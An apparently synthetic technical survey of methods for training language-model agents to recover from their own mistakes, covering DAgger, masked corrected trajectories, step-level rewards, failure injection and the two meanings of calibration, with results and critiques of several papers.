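# Training language-model agents to recover from errors: corrected trajectories, trajectory-level rewards, calibration and data costs

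## Agents, trajectories and why mistakes accumulate

A language-model agent works on a task by acting in an environment, such as a web browser or a code repository, reading the result and acting again. A run can last for hundreds of steps, and later steps build on earlier ones, so an early mistake can spoil a lot of competent work. Researchers train agents to recover from mistakes in two main ways. They fine-tune the model on example runs, including runs that contain a mistake and its repair, or they score whole runs and adjust the model to produce more of the high-scoring kind. Related research trains agents to estimate, partway through a run, whether they will succeed. Most published experiments use open models of roughly 8 to 35 billion parameters, so their numbers are a poor guide to the strongest models of December 2026.

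### A run that goes wrong at step 3

In *CUA-Recovery*, a benchmark for agents that operate a desktop computer, Hu, Li and colleagues (2026) describe a run in which a user asks for his usual order from the restaurant chain Sweetgreen. The agent, running on the model Kimi-K3, fails to open the order history at step 3 but carries on. The error becomes explicit only forty steps later, when the agent reports that the task is complete.

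The full record of such a run (the task, then every thought, action and observation in order) is its trajectory. In the notation of Li, Qiang and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents*, the task is $x$, the action at step $t$ is $a_t$, reasoning included, and the observation that comes back is $o_t$. The agent's state is the history so far:

$$s_t = (x, a_1, o_1, \ldots, a_{t-1}, o_{t-1})$$

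The policy is the model viewed as a rule for choosing the next action. It assigns a probability $\pi(a_t \mid s_t)$ to each possible action $a_t$, given the history $s_t$.

This history shows only part of the machine's state. A wrong action can change a file or a database without changing anything on the screen, and agents in the evaluation by Hu and colleagues keep only the 20 most recent screenshots. In another of their cases, an agent looks for a user's latest tax return on a page that lists both the 2023 and 2024 filings. Its click works, but it opens the 2023 filing. In a third run, the agent miscounts a list of ten award categories as nine and orders nine trophies.

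Errors in this collection often became explicit late. The team labelled 619 failed runs by six agents. In 602 of them, the error became explicit before the run ended, though only at the final step in 60% of those cases. The median delay was 17 steps.

### Learning from an expert's runs

The simplest way to train an agent is imitation. Researchers collect expert trajectories, meaning runs by a skilled person or by a stronger model (the teacher), and train another model (the student) to make the expert's actions more probable. This is supervised fine-tuning, or SFT; in robotics the same procedure goes by the name of behaviour cloning. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *STeCa*, a method for training agents to correct themselves, write the quantity to minimise as

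$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{e \sim \mathcal{D}}\left[\sum_{t} \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid e_{t-1})\right]$$

Here $\mathcal{D}$ is the set of expert trajectories, $\theta$ stands for the model's weights, $a_t$ is the expert's action at step $t$, and $e_{t-1}$ is everything that came before it.

The model takes the task and the history as input and assigns a probability to each possible next token, which is a word or a fragment of one. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token the expert wrote, summed over all the tokens in the expert's actions. Training reduces this loss by adjusting only the model's weights. A token given a probability of 0.99 adds about 0.01 to the loss, while one given 0.5 adds about 0.69, so training has the most effect where the model gave the expert's token a low probability. Observations stay in the input, but the loss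 excludes them because the environment writes them and the agent never has to, a practice called loss masking.

The expert produced every history in that formula. If the expert never opened the wrong tax return, no example shows how to go back from one. The loss doesn't train the student on such states, so its behaviour there depends on its earlier training. Wang and colleagues conclude that training only on successful trajectories prevents agents from correcting themselves. "Prevents" is probably too strong, because a base model has been trained on a lot of text in which people fix mistakes, and a successful run can contain a small slip and its repair. But examples of correction are scarce. Hu and colleagues compared seven existing training sets for agents that use computers or phones and found that four contained only perfect trajectories. Only one had explicit corrections, and each came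 immediately after an artificially injected error, so that set has no examples resembling a mistake that goes unnoticed for 17 steps.

### Covariate shift

Once deployed, the student acts on its own. Small deviations from the expert lead it to states that the expert never visited. Its training helps less there, so it becomes more likely to deviate further. The difference between the states in the training data and those the trained model reaches is called covariate shift.

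The classic analysis comes from Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*. Suppose that a run lasts $T$ steps, that each step costs between 0 and 1, and that $J$ is the expected total cost. Suppose also that the student differs from the expert with probability $\varepsilon$ on states the expert visits. Then

$$J(\text{student}) \le J(\text{expert}) + T^2\varepsilon$$

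The square arises because the student has a chance of about $\varepsilon$ of going astray at each of $T$ steps, and in the worst case it then gets every remaining step wrong, which can be nearly $T$ more mistakes. Ross and colleagues show that real problems can behave this way, using an example from an earlier paper by Kääriäinen on predicting sequences. With an error rate of 0.1%, the example's formula gives about 1.8 expected mistakes over 60 steps and 6.7 over 120, so doubling the length nearly quadruples the mistakes. If errors did not carry over from one step to the next, the figures would be 0.06 and 0.12.

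Their second result concerns a student whose error rate is $\varepsilon$ on its own states:

$$J(\text{student}) \le J(\text{expert}) + uT\varepsilon$$

The new quantity $u$ is the most that a single wrong action can add to the cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. In the proof, the student controls one more step at a time before the expert takes over, and each extra step adds at most $u$ times the chance that the two disagree. The extra cost therefore grows linearly with $T$, provided that $u$ stays small. It is small when the agent wrongly opens a tax return, because the expert closes it and loses only a couple of steps. If the agent has already ordered and paid for nine trophies, $u$ may be as large as $T$, and the growth can again be quadratic. Getting a low error rate on the student's own states requires data from those states, which Ross and colleagues introduced the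 DAgger algorithm to collect.

Later work found that the quadratic bound is too pessimistic for some kinds of imitation. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) analyses training with the logarithmic loss, which SFT uses, when the same weights are used at every step. If the expert is deterministic and the student can represent the expert's policy exactly, the gap to the expert grows only linearly with the number of steps. If the total reward for a run is also capped, as it is when runs are scored only as success or failure, the gap need not grow with the number of steps.

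The requirement that the student be able to represent the expert may well fail when a model of 8 billion parameters imitates a much larger one. Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025) studied this case in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, and give the distillation of a strong teacher into a weaker student as one example. They proved that ordinary next-token training can then return a model whose distance from the expert grows with sequence length, even though the best model available to the student would have stayed close. Their lower bound also covers the step-by-step losses used in DAgger-like methods, so in theory data from the student's own states does not eliminate the problem. How close a particular agent comes to these worst cases has to be measured.

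Two groups have measured the drift in software agents. *Imitation Learning for Multi-Turn LM Agents via On-Policy Expert Corrections* (Lauffer, Deng and colleagues, 2025) compares two student models with their teacher, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, after the students were fine-tuned on the teacher's runs. Each model attempted ten bug-fixing tasks 50 times. The researchers converted the history at each turn into a vector and measured the distance between the students' vectors and the teacher's. The distance fell until about turn 10, rose sharply until turn 30 and kept rising after that. Some of the distance may reflect harmless differences in working style, because the measure does not separate style from error.

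Li and colleagues instead compared the token probabilities of a 4-billion-parameter student with its teacher's, on histories that the student had produced. The divergence fell from roughly 0.27 to 0.10 early in SFT, then rose to about 0.126 with further training on the teacher's runs. The additional training had made the student less like its teacher in the situations that the student's own actions led to.

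### How fast errors add up

If each step of a 60-step run has a 2% chance of an error that ruins the run, the chance of finishing without such an error is $0.98^{60}$, or about 30%. If the agent repairs half of its errors in time, the chance of a ruinous error falls to 1% per step, and the chance of finishing without one rises to $0.99^{60}$, or about 55%.

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turn the same arithmetic around. With a success probability of $p$ at each step, the longest run that an agent completes with probability $s$ is about

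$$H_s = \frac{\ln s}{\ln p}$$

An agent with a 98% chance of getting each step right has even odds of completing a task of roughly 34 steps, and at 99% the length rises to 69. Repairing half the errors therefore doubles the length of task the agent can manage, just as making half as many errors would.

All of this assumes that an error is equally likely at every step, regardless of what happened earlier. Sinha and colleagues tested that assumption with a deliberately simple task that requires no planning or outside knowledge. The model receives a dictionary that pairs words with numbers, and at each turn it looks up a word and adds its number to a running total. Qwen3-32B, with step-by-step reasoning turned off, was almost perfect on the first turn, but its chance of an error-free run fell below 50% within 15 turns.

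The researchers then inserted wrong totals into the history at rates they chose. The more errors the history contained, the worse the models did at turn 100, including models with more than 200 billion parameters. For such models, assuming that errors are independent is too optimistic, because one error makes others more likely. But Qwen3 models that reason before answering kept the same accuracy at turn 100 even when every earlier answer was wrong. Most current agents also reason before they act, so the finding may not apply to them, although a corrupted spreadsheet is much harder to recover from than a wrong running total.

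The independence assumption can also fail in the other direction. Suppose that half of all tasks carry no risk of error and the other half carry a 4% risk per step. The average risk is still 2% per step, but about 54% of 60-step runs contain no errors, which is close to the success rate of an agent that repairs half its errors. A success rate alone is therefore not enough to distinguish recovery from an uneven mix of tasks.

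It is unclear whether agents can be expected to repair half of their mistakes. When Hu and colleagues had agents resume their own failed runs without any warning, the best of six, GPT 5.5, completed at most 25.5% of the tasks in at least one of three attempts. Newer models have since overtaken it. The test is also harsh, since it starts from errors that the agent had already failed to undo once and excludes mistakes that agents catch straight away. Better recovery could still improve performance. *Lost in Recovery* (2026) reports that, on two desktop benchmarks, returning agents to an ideal earlier state helped more than simply resetting the environment.

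### Scoring the run or scoring the step

Imitation learning requires an expert to imitate. The alternative is to let the agent act and reward what works, rewarding either the whole run or individual steps.

A trajectory-level reward is one score for a whole run. It often comes from a verifier, a program that checks whether the task was completed and returns 1 or 0. The score can also be graded. Hu and colleagues, for example, use a weighted share of the criteria that a run meets. Such a reward gives a run with a mistake and a successful repair the same score as a flawless one, which is useful for training recovery. However, it doesn't identify the step that caused a failure, so a zero for the Sweetgreen run doesn't show that the trouble began at step 3.

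A step-level reward scores each action separately. Wang and colleagues estimate it by stopping after an action, letting the agent finish the task several times from that point, and averaging the results:

$$r_s(s_t, a_t) = \mathbb{E}\,[\,r_o \mid \text{history up to and including } a_t\,]$$

where $r_o$ is the outcome reward of the completed run. If four of five continuations succeed before some action and one of five succeeds after it, that action is the likely culprit. The price is computation. Five continuations for each step of a 40-step run means 200 partial runs, and five yes-or-no outcomes still give only a rough estimate, with a standard error of about 0.22 when the true chance is one half. The score also depends on who does the continuing. The same wrong click costs an agent less once it has learned to recover.

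### Two meanings of "calibration"

Papers on this subject use "calibration" for two different things. In the older, statistical sense it concerns confidence: of all the runs to which an agent gives a 70% chance of success, about 70% should succeed. Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, applies this at every step, so that the stated confidence $c_t$ should match the probability that the run eventually succeeds given the history so far:

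$$c_t \approx P(Y = 1 \mid h_t)$$

$Y$ is 1 if the run succeeds, and $h_t$ is the history. Hathidara chose eventual success over the correctness of the current step because long tasks usually have many valid routes, so there is no clear definition of a correct step.

Confidence estimates can match success rates without being useful. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) points out that a constant guess at the average success rate is perfectly calibrated. For example, an agent that completes 30% of its tasks is calibrated if it reports 30% confidence every time, but this doesn't help its user decide which runs to stop.

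The other sense of calibration is correcting what the agent does. Wang and colleagues use "trajectory calibration" to mean finding the action at which a run went wrong and replacing it with a better one. *Agentic Confidence Calibration* (Zhang, Xiong and Wu, 2026) calls its method "Holistic Trajectory Calibration", but this is calibration in the statistical sense. The method estimates the probability of success from the record of a run, without changing the agent's actions. "Calibrated confidence" is a clearer name for the first idea and "correction" for the second. An agent can have either without the other; for example, it can accurately estimate its chance of success at 5% and still be unable to correct its mistakes.

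## Fine-tuning on trajectories that contain a mistake and its correction

Expert runs contain few mistakes, so researchers who want to train a model to recover from them have to build the examples. A corrected trajectory needs a wrong action, a passage where the agent notices it, and a repair that leads to a finished task. The wrong action can come from the student model's attempts or a teacher model's failed runs, or researchers can invent it.

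### Reading a mistake without learning to make it

Supervised fine-tuning makes every action in its training examples more probable, including the wrong ones. But the mistake has to stay in the context, because the correction makes no sense without it. The usual solution is to mask the loss on wrong actions, as is already done for observations.

*Training LLM-Based Agents with Synthetic Self-Reflected Trajectories and Partial Masking* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an agent shopping for a long-handled beige bath brush for under 40 dollars. The agent chooses green by mistake, and a teacher model supplies the correction.

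| Part of the run | Written by | Trained on? |
|---|---|---|
| The shopping request | User | No |
| Thought, then a search | Student | Yes |
| List of products | Environment | No |
| Thought, then a click on the first product | Student | Yes |
| Product page with a choice of colours | Environment | No |
| Thought about green, then a click on green | Student | No, masked as wrong |
| Updated page | Environment | No |
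| Thought that the request was for beige, then a click on beige | Teacher | Yes |
| Updated page | Environment | No |
| Thought, then a click on "buy now" | Student | Yes |

Every row stays in the input for the rows after it. The mask affects only the loss, where it multiplies each action's term by a switch $m_t$:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{mask}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t m_t \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid e_{t-1})\right]$$

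Here $m_t$ is 0 for an action marked as wrong and 1 for any other action.

Suppose there is no mask, each colour is a single token, and the student gives beige a probability of 0.85 and green 0.10. As a training target, green adds 2.30 to the loss, while beige would add only 0.16. Training raises the target token's score in proportion to one minus its probability, so the push towards green is 0.90, six times the 0.15 that a correct example would give to beige.

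The later correction doesn't cancel this, because it isn't yet in the input when the model chooses a colour. Training on the whole run therefore teaches the model to click green and then go back, which wastes two steps in a shop and does serious damage where an action can't be undone. With the mask, the model still learns what to do after a wrong click, but the wrong click doesn't become less likely. Masking also requires a person or program to decide which actions to mask.

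### A teacher that interrupts the student

Chen and colleagues call their method STeP. They began with 5,618 successful expert runs in three simulated environments: ALFWorld (household chores), SciWorld (school science experiments) and WebShop (online shopping). They fine-tuned LLaMA2-7B-Chat on a random half of these runs, which taught it the basics, and then had it attempt the tasks from the other half.

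After each step of an attempt, a larger teacher model, Qwen1.5-110B-Chat, judged whether the step was right, given the task, the history, the student's action and the environment's response. If the step was wrong, the teacher wrote a short first-person reflection in the student's voice and a corrective action. That action then ran in the environment, and the student continued from there. The researchers kept runs that ended in complete success and contained at least one correction, but discarded those with many wrong steps, which left 708 trajectories. They then went back to the original LLaMA2 model and trained it on these trajectories together with the first half of the expert runs.

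The results, on a scale from 0 to 1, favour the corrections. Training on half of the expert runs gave an average reward of 0.624, and training on all of them gave 0.636. Half of the expert runs plus the 708 corrected ones gave 0.672. So 708 corrected runs added 0.048, while about 2,800 further expert runs added only 0.012. (Chen and colleagues put the average improvement over the full expert set at 9.2%, but their own averages imply 5.7%.)

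Correction may not explain all of the improvement. The corrected runs come from tasks where the student made mistakes, whereas the additional expert runs must include many tasks it could already do, so the method also selects harder examples. It also adds a second teacher alongside GPT-4, which wrote the thoughts in the expert runs.

The advantage was smaller with other base models. The average score rose from 0.583 to 0.589 for Mistral-7B and from 0.657 to 0.670 for LLaMA3-8B, and both models did worse on SciWorld than after ordinary SFT. Training on the expert runs first and the corrected ones afterwards, instead of mixing them, lowered LLaMA2's score on unfamiliar SciWorld tasks from 0.660 to 0.550. The researchers attribute the drop to forgetting.

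The evidence for masking is also mixed. Without masking, the average score fell only from 0.672 to 0.665. The unmasked model was worse on WebShop and SciWorld but much better on familiar ALFWorld tasks, scoring 0.816 against 0.716. Chen and colleagues suggest that ALFWorld is more tolerant of wrong actions, which is plausible, since looking in the wrong cupboard does little harm.

The teacher was not very good at the tasks itself, averaging 0.471 with one worked example in its prompt and scoring only about 0.2 on SciWorld. Its corrections still helped a student that ended up scoring well above it. Judging a step after seeing its result is probably easier than planning a whole run.

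### Joining a bad run to a good one

*Agent-R* (Yuan, Chen and colleagues, 2025) builds corrections from the student's own runs, without a stronger expert. It collects the runs by Monte Carlo tree search, which tries several actions from the same point, continues each one to the end of the run and spends more attempts on the branches that score well. This produces a tree of runs that share a beginning and then diverge. The search is used only to collect training data.

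The survey *When LLM Meets Tree Search* (2026) sets out how Agent-R sorts runs by their final reward $r$, using two thresholds:

$$r(\text{bad}) < \beta < r(\text{good}) \le 1, \qquad r(\text{good}) > \alpha$$

The threshold $\alpha$ rises as training proceeds, so later rounds accept only better endings.

The model being trained then reads a bad run and identifies the first action it can recognise as wrong. Yuan and colleagues cut the run there and attach a good run that branches from the same point in the tree. The model is trained on the joined runs, and the process is repeated.

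Where the bad run is cut affects what the model learns. Cutting at the end would teach the model to keep going until failure was obvious, while cutting at a mistake it can't yet recognise would train it to imitate a change of course without recognising the reason for it. A model that improves should be able to find earlier mistakes in the next round, but a mistake it never recognises, such as a miscounted list, stays in the data as if it were correct.

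Joining runs can also create a false history. The good branch starts before the wrong action, so its observations come from an environment where that action never happened. In a web shop this hardly matters, because the agent can return to the earlier page. But if the wrong action deleted a file, the joined record may show a repair that could not have worked, unless someone checks it by replaying it in the environment. STeP avoids this problem by executing each correction immediately.

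Yuan and colleagues report a 5.59% gain over their baselines across three interactive environments and say that the trained agents avoid getting stuck in loops.

### Finding the wrong step by its effect on success

Wang and colleagues look for the mistake with step-level rewards. Their method, STeCa, starts with an agent fine-tuned on expert runs. The agent takes an exploratory action after an expert action, and the researchers estimate the step-level reward of each from five continuations. Call the two estimates $q_{\text{expert}}$ and $q_{\text{explored}}$. The exploratory action counts as a deviation if

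$$q_{\text{explored}} < q_{\text{expert}} + \delta$$

In the experiments $\delta$ was 0, so any drop in the estimate counted.

With only five continuations per estimate, this rule must raise many false alarms. If the true chance of success is 80% both before and after a harmless action, the second estimate will fall below the first by luck about a third of the time. Asking GPT-4o to score the steps instead gave nearly the same final results with less computation.

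When the rule detects a deviation, exploration stops. GPT-4o receives the history, the deviating action and the expert's action at that point, and writes a reflective thought that leads to the expert's action. The rest of the expert's run follows. In the training objective as Wang and colleagues write it, the history ends just before the deviation, so the student learns to reconsider and take the expert's action without seeing a mistake that has already taken effect. This keeps the observations accurate, and it limits the harm from false alarms because the target is always an expert action. But it makes the training less like real recovery, in which the wrong action has already changed the environment.

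Wang and colleagues worried that an agent trained only on corrections would have trouble recognising when it was right. They therefore added two other kinds of data: successful runs that the agent had found by itself, and the expert's version of the remaining steps in runs that failed. In what they call reinforced training, each example gets a weight:

$$w_{\text{corrected}} = 1 + \eta\, d, \qquad w_{\text{expert}} = 1 + \eta\, d, \qquad w_{\text{explored}} = 1 - \eta\, d$$

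The distance $d$ lies between 0 and 1 and measures how much two runs differ, after an alignment that allows for their different lengths. For corrected and expert examples, it compares the example with the faulty run it replaces, so larger repairs count for more. For a success that the agent found by itself, it compares the run with the expert's, so detours count for less. Training then increases

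$$\mathbb{E}\left[\,w \cdot \log \pi_\theta(\text{run} \mid \text{history})\,\right]$$

summed over the three kinds of data.

This has the form of a policy gradient, the standard way to adjust a model in reinforcement learning. But the runs come from a fixed collection and none of the weights is negative, so it amounts to SFT in which some examples count more than others. On ALFWorld the researchers set $\eta$ to 0.01, which keeps every weight between 0.99 and 1.01. Replacing reinforced training with plain SFT lowered the score on familiar ALFWorld tasks from 74.3% to 72.1%. If both versions used the same examples, weights so close to 1 can hardly explain the drop. Chance is a likelier explanation, since the drop is about three of the 140 test tasks.

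With Llama-2-7B-Chat as the base model, STeCa solved 76.1% of unfamiliar ALFWorld tasks, compared with 67.2% after SFT on expert runs. On VirtualHome, another simulation of household activities, the figures were 63.6% and 57.7%. STeCa beat IPR, the best competing method, which trains on preferences between better and worse steps, by less than two points on both benchmarks.

Wang and colleagues also tested recovery by starting agents from histories that already contained deviating actions. STeCa's success rate hardly changed, while the other methods' rates fell a lot. On unfamiliar VirtualHome tasks with such histories, STeCa scored 14.8% higher than IPR in relative terms. However, the reflections need to be written by a capable model. When the base agent wrote its own, success on unfamiliar ALFWorld tasks fell to 73.3%, below IPR's 74.7%.

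### Injected failures

Tools can fail through no fault of the agent, by timing out, returning garbled data or refusing access. *PALADIN* (Vuddanti, Chittiprolu and colleagues, 2025) trains agents on these failures and on mistakes in the agents' own tool calls. It starts with tasks from ToolBench, a collection of problems that agents solve by calling external services. A program injects a chosen failure at a chosen turn and cuts the run off there. GPT-5 then writes the continuation, guided by a dictionary of more than 55 failures and their remedies. After a timeout, for example, the agent should wait and retry, with longer pauses each time. After a refusal for lack of permission, it should stop and report the problem, because retrying would be futile.

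Each corrective passage begins with the label "Recovery:", which the training objective uses:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{PALADIN}} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}} + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{rec}}$$

$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}$ is the ordinary loss on successful runs, and $\mathcal{L}_{\text{rec}}$ is the same loss restricted to the tokens after a recovery label. A recovery token that appears in both terms has a weight of $1 + \lambda$. PALADIN thus gives the repair more weight, whereas STeP removes the mistake from the loss. The difference matters little for a timeout, because the failure arrives as an observation, which ordinary loss masking already excludes. It matters when the agent itself wrote a malformed request, because PALADIN's extra term does not stop the student from learning that request too.

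The training set has about 50,000 runs, 80% of which contain failures. At run time, the system also looks up the stored failure most similar to the current one and applies its stored remedy. The recovery rates below are percentages on the team's own test, PaladinEval. The CRITIC-style baseline has a critic model that checks each tool call and has access to a list of ready-made remedies 70% of the time.

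| Base model | Training on ToolBench's successful runs | CRITIC-style baseline | PALADIN without lookup | PALADIN with lookup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 49.2 | 63.4 | 48.6 | 79.8 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 32.8 | 76.3 | 61.4 | 89.7 |
| Qwen-2.5-14B | 33.5 | 81.7 | 73.3 | 94.7 |
| AM-Thinking V1 | 51.4 | 89.9 | 81.2 | 96.1 |

The column without lookup is the best guide to what the model learned from training. In that column, three of the four models recovered far more often after PALADIN training than after training on successful runs, but Llama-3.1-8B did no better. For all four models, PALADIN without lookup did worse than the CRITIC-style baseline, so much of the main result comes from looking up the right remedy.

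These rates are also hard to compare with success rates elsewhere. "Recovery" seems to cover more than completing the task, since the remedies include stopping gracefully and reporting the problem. GPT-5 wrote the training corrections, simulated the tools and graded the answers, which may favour a model trained to write like GPT-5. The runs are also short, with Gemma averaging about three steps per task (its efficiency score, defined as one divided by the average number of steps, was 0.312).

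The written repairs seem to matter. When Vuddanti and colleagues trained models on injected failures without GPT-5's continuations, the models tended to retry once and often failed to change plan or switch to another tool when they should have.

*Agentic-DPO* (Chen and Yuille, 2026) samples a plausible wrong action from the student at a point where the expert's action is known, then trains the student to prefer the expert's action. Unlike masking, this directly makes the wrong action less likely relative to the right one. In one variant, an earlier mistake and its correction are also inserted into the history, while the action to be learned stays the same. This variant teaches only part of recovery, because the student practises continuing after a correction that someone else has made.

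Removing these histories barely affected accuracy on the standard version of StableToolBench, a benchmark for tool use. For Qwen3.5-2B, accuracy fell from 90.9% to 89.2%. On a version with altered tool names, formats and other details, it fell from 85.5% to 78.5%, and Gemma3-4B's accuracy fell by a similar amount. The inserted mistakes evidently make the student less dependent on tidy input. This test doesn't measure how often the student repairs its own mistakes.

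### Keeping failed runs and masking their wrong steps

The usual way to build a training set from a teacher's runs is rejection sampling, which means running the teacher many times and keeping only the successes. In *Step Rejection Fine-Tuning*, Slinko, Zavidnyi and colleagues (2026) keep the failures too. They checked 20 failed runs on programming tasks by hand and classed at most 24% of the steps as mistakes. The other steps included a lot of competent work, such as finding the relevant files.

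In their method, a critic model, Claude 4 Sonnet, labels every step of each failed run as good, unnecessary or harmful. The method keeps harmful steps in the input but masks them from the loss. JetBrains Research's *Step Rejection Fine-Tuning*, a blog post by the same team, explains that cutting a run at its first mistake would discard everything after it, including any repair, while deleting the mistake would create a run that never happened. Masking avoids both problems, and the student can still learn from a repair that the teacher made partway through a run that eventually failed.

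The team sampled 5,000 successful and 5,000 failed runs from SWE-smith, a public set of about 25,000 attempts at programming tasks, 39% of which succeeded. Labelling the failures cost $660, or about 13 cents each. The team fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct and tested the resulting models on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues for an agent to fix. Each trained model attempted the whole set seven times.

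| Training data | Issues resolved (%) |
|---|---|
| None (base model) | 7.0 |
| 5,000 failures | 28.5 |
| 5,000 failures, masked | 29.7 |
| 5,000 successes | 30.9 |
| 5,000 successes and 5,000 failures | 28.5 |
| 5,000 successes and 5,000 failures, failures masked | 32.2 |
| 5,000 successes and 5,000 failures, both masked | 29.4 |

Training on failed runs without masking gave the largest gain, raising the model's score from 7.0% to 28.5%. JetBrains Research points out that a student can learn how a stronger model reasons and uses its tools even from failed runs. Avoiding the teacher's mistakes has a much smaller effect.

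The gain from masking seems to be real. Using failures alone, Slinko and colleagues trained three models without masking and two with it, and found that masking added 1.1 points (95% confidence interval 0.4 to 1.8). When they mixed successes and failures, masking the failures raised the rate from 28.5% to 32.2% on the same 10,000 runs.

The main gain over rejection sampling, from 30.9% to 32.2%, is less certain because the 1.3-point difference is no larger than the variation between training runs. The three models trained on identical unmasked failures scored 27.7%, 28.8% and 29.1%. Under both methods, the model solved 45.8% of issues in at least one of seven attempts, so the failed runs made the student more consistent without widening the range of issues it could fix.

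Also masking the harmful steps in the successful runs lowered the score to 29.4%. Slinko and colleagues' critic had flagged only 4.1% of the steps in those runs, so either wrongly masking a few steps does surprising damage or the drop is more noise.

The critic often mislabelled steps. On 444 steps that the researchers labelled by hand, it found only 28% of the harmful ones, and about 40% of the steps it called harmful were not. Most of the teacher's mistakes therefore stayed in the loss. Even so, the masked failures were more useful than the unmasked ones, and a better critic might increase the gain. SWE-bench measures only whether the student resolved the issue in the end, so it is unknown whether the student got better at recovering.

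### Corrections against more ordinary data

Researchers usually add corrected trajectories to other training data, and more data tends to help whatever it contains, so any improvement may not come from the corrections. A fair test would add the same amount of ordinary successful data to the baseline's training set.

STeP comes closest among these methods. Its baseline was trained on 5,618 expert runs, while STeP itself used about 3,500 runs of both kinds, so its gain can't be due to the number of runs. The selection of harder tasks may still contribute.

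Step Rejection Fine-Tuning has the opposite imbalance, comparing training on 10,000 runs with training on 5,000 successful ones. SWE-smith contains roughly 9,750 successful runs, so the paper could have compared sets of nearly equal size. Because it didn't, the 1.3-point gain could just as easily come from the number of added runs as from their content.

STeCa's additional examples include both corrections and ordinary successes, so their effects are hard to separate. Vuddanti and colleagues compared PALADIN with an agent trained on ToolBench's successful runs, but did not equalise the amount of data. Hu and colleagues matched the number of training tokens and found that training on recoveries from agents' real failures worked much better than training on ordinary successes.

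### Do invented errors resemble real ones?

An agent trained on artificial mistakes may be no better at handling its own. Hu and colleagues compared the root causes of their 619 labelled failures with the errors in two existing training sets. In the real failures, 57.3% of root causes were errors of planning or perception, such as creating events in the wrong calendar application. Another 23.5% were errors about when to stop, and only 19.1% were errors of execution, such as a click that misses its target.

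The training sets have nearly the reverse mix of errors. Hu and colleagues estimate that execution errors make up 71.2% of the errors in GUI-Reflection, whose creators injected them, and 84.3% in AgentNet, where they come from human demonstrators. The mismatch isn't only due to injected errors, since AgentNet's occurred naturally and people make different kinds of errors from language models.

This objection applies strongly to PALADIN. Most of its failures are visible in the next observation, often as an error code. An agent that learns to retry after a timeout gets no practice in noticing that it opened last year's tax return. Vuddanti and colleagues tested their agents on types of failure missing from the dictionary and report recovery rates above 79%, but they injected those failures too, in the same simulator.

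Injection is still useful for failures that originate outside the agent, such as service timeouts, because an injected example can be almost identical to a real one. Waiting for enough natural outages to build a training set would be slow. The researcher also knows exactly where an injected error is, whereas Slinko and colleagues' critic often failed to locate the error exactly.

The objection about types of error applies less to STeP, STeCa and Agent-R, because their wrong actions come from the agents being trained. Step Rejection Fine-Tuning also uses real mistakes, but they are the teacher's. The timing of the repair is a bigger problem. STeP's teacher intervenes right after the wrong step, STeCa corrects the first deviation, and Agent-R cuts at the first error the model detects. In the failures Hu and colleagues studied, 78.1% of errors became explicit only three or more steps after they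 occurred. By then the agent may have copied a wrong figure into several documents, and going back one step will not fix them.

Training on corrections made soon after the mistake could still help with errors that become explicit late, because they may have been detectable much earlier. For example, the year on a tax return is visible as soon as the document opens, so an agent that checks its last step would catch a wrong year before it affects later steps. This won't work if the evidence only appears later, or if the agent misreads the page again when it checks.

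Settling the matter would require training the same student model on equal amounts of injected and naturally occurring errors, with both immediate and delayed repairs, and testing it on its own failures. The experiments on STeP, STeCa, PALADIN and Step Rejection Fine-Tuning don't include that comparison.

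## Corrections collected from the model's own failures

A student model working alone makes plenty of realistic mistakes, but getting a good continuation from each one is hard. Robotics researchers faced this problem long before language models acted as agents, and most current methods are variations on their solution.

### The DAgger algorithm

Ross and colleagues proposed DAgger, short for "dataset aggregation". The student decides where a run goes, and the expert shows what to do there. The algorithm works in rounds:

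1. The expert performs the task, and the researchers train a first student on its runs.
2. The student performs the task. The expert may take some of the steps.
3. For every state in the new runs, the expert gives the action it would take.
4. The researchers add these pairs of states and actions to the pairs from earlier rounds.
5. They train a new student on the whole collection and return to step 2.
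6. After the last round, they keep the student that does best on validation tasks.

In round $i$, a mixture of the two policies controls the run:

$$\pi_i = \beta_i\,\pi^* + (1-\beta_i)\,\hat{\pi}_i$$

Here $\pi^*$ is the expert, $\hat{\pi}_i$ is the current student, and $\beta_i$ is the probability that the expert takes any given step. This probability is normally 1 in the first round, when there is no student yet, and the theory requires its average over the rounds to shrink towards zero. Ross and colleagues found that setting it to zero from the second round on often worked best.

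When the student is in control, the expert's answers don't change the run. Suppose a student opens the 2023 tax return instead of the 2024 one. The expert says to close it, but the student carries on and copies the wrong income into a form, so the expert must also say what to do from there. The collection therefore includes states from well after a mistake, which STeP can't provide because it interrupts immediately. Keeping the old data also matters because a student trained only on its latest failures could repeat earlier ones.

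With a number of rounds roughly proportional to $uT$, and unlimited data in each, at least one of the students satisfies

$$J(\text{student}) \le J(\text{expert}) + uT\varepsilon_N + O(1)$$

As before, $T$ is the length of the run and $u$ is the most that one wrong action can reduce performance if the expert then takes over. The new term $\varepsilon_N$ is the average error of the best single policy the student could represent, measured on the states from all $N$ rounds. The proof also assumes a strongly convex loss, which neural networks don't have, so DAgger is a sensible method for language models but has no guarantee there.

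It is also awkward to apply. The environment never executes the expert's answers while the student is in control, so a verifier can't check whether they would have worked. With language models, the expert must also read a long history and write new reasoning for each answer, and most of that reasoning has no effect on the run.

### Letting the expert finish the run

Lauffer and colleagues avoid the checking problem with what they call on-policy expert corrections. The student starts a programming task, and the expert takes over at a random turn between 0 and 30. Before the switch, the software rewrites the history in the expert's format, and nobody tells the expert that another model took the earlier turns. The researchers discard the run if the student submits a patch before the expert takes over. Otherwise the expert finishes the task, and they keep the run only if the expert's patch passes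 the unit tests. They mask the student's turns during training.

In one example, the student spends 29 turns failing to find a bug. The expert then takes over, finds the bug, writes and tests a patch, and solves the task.

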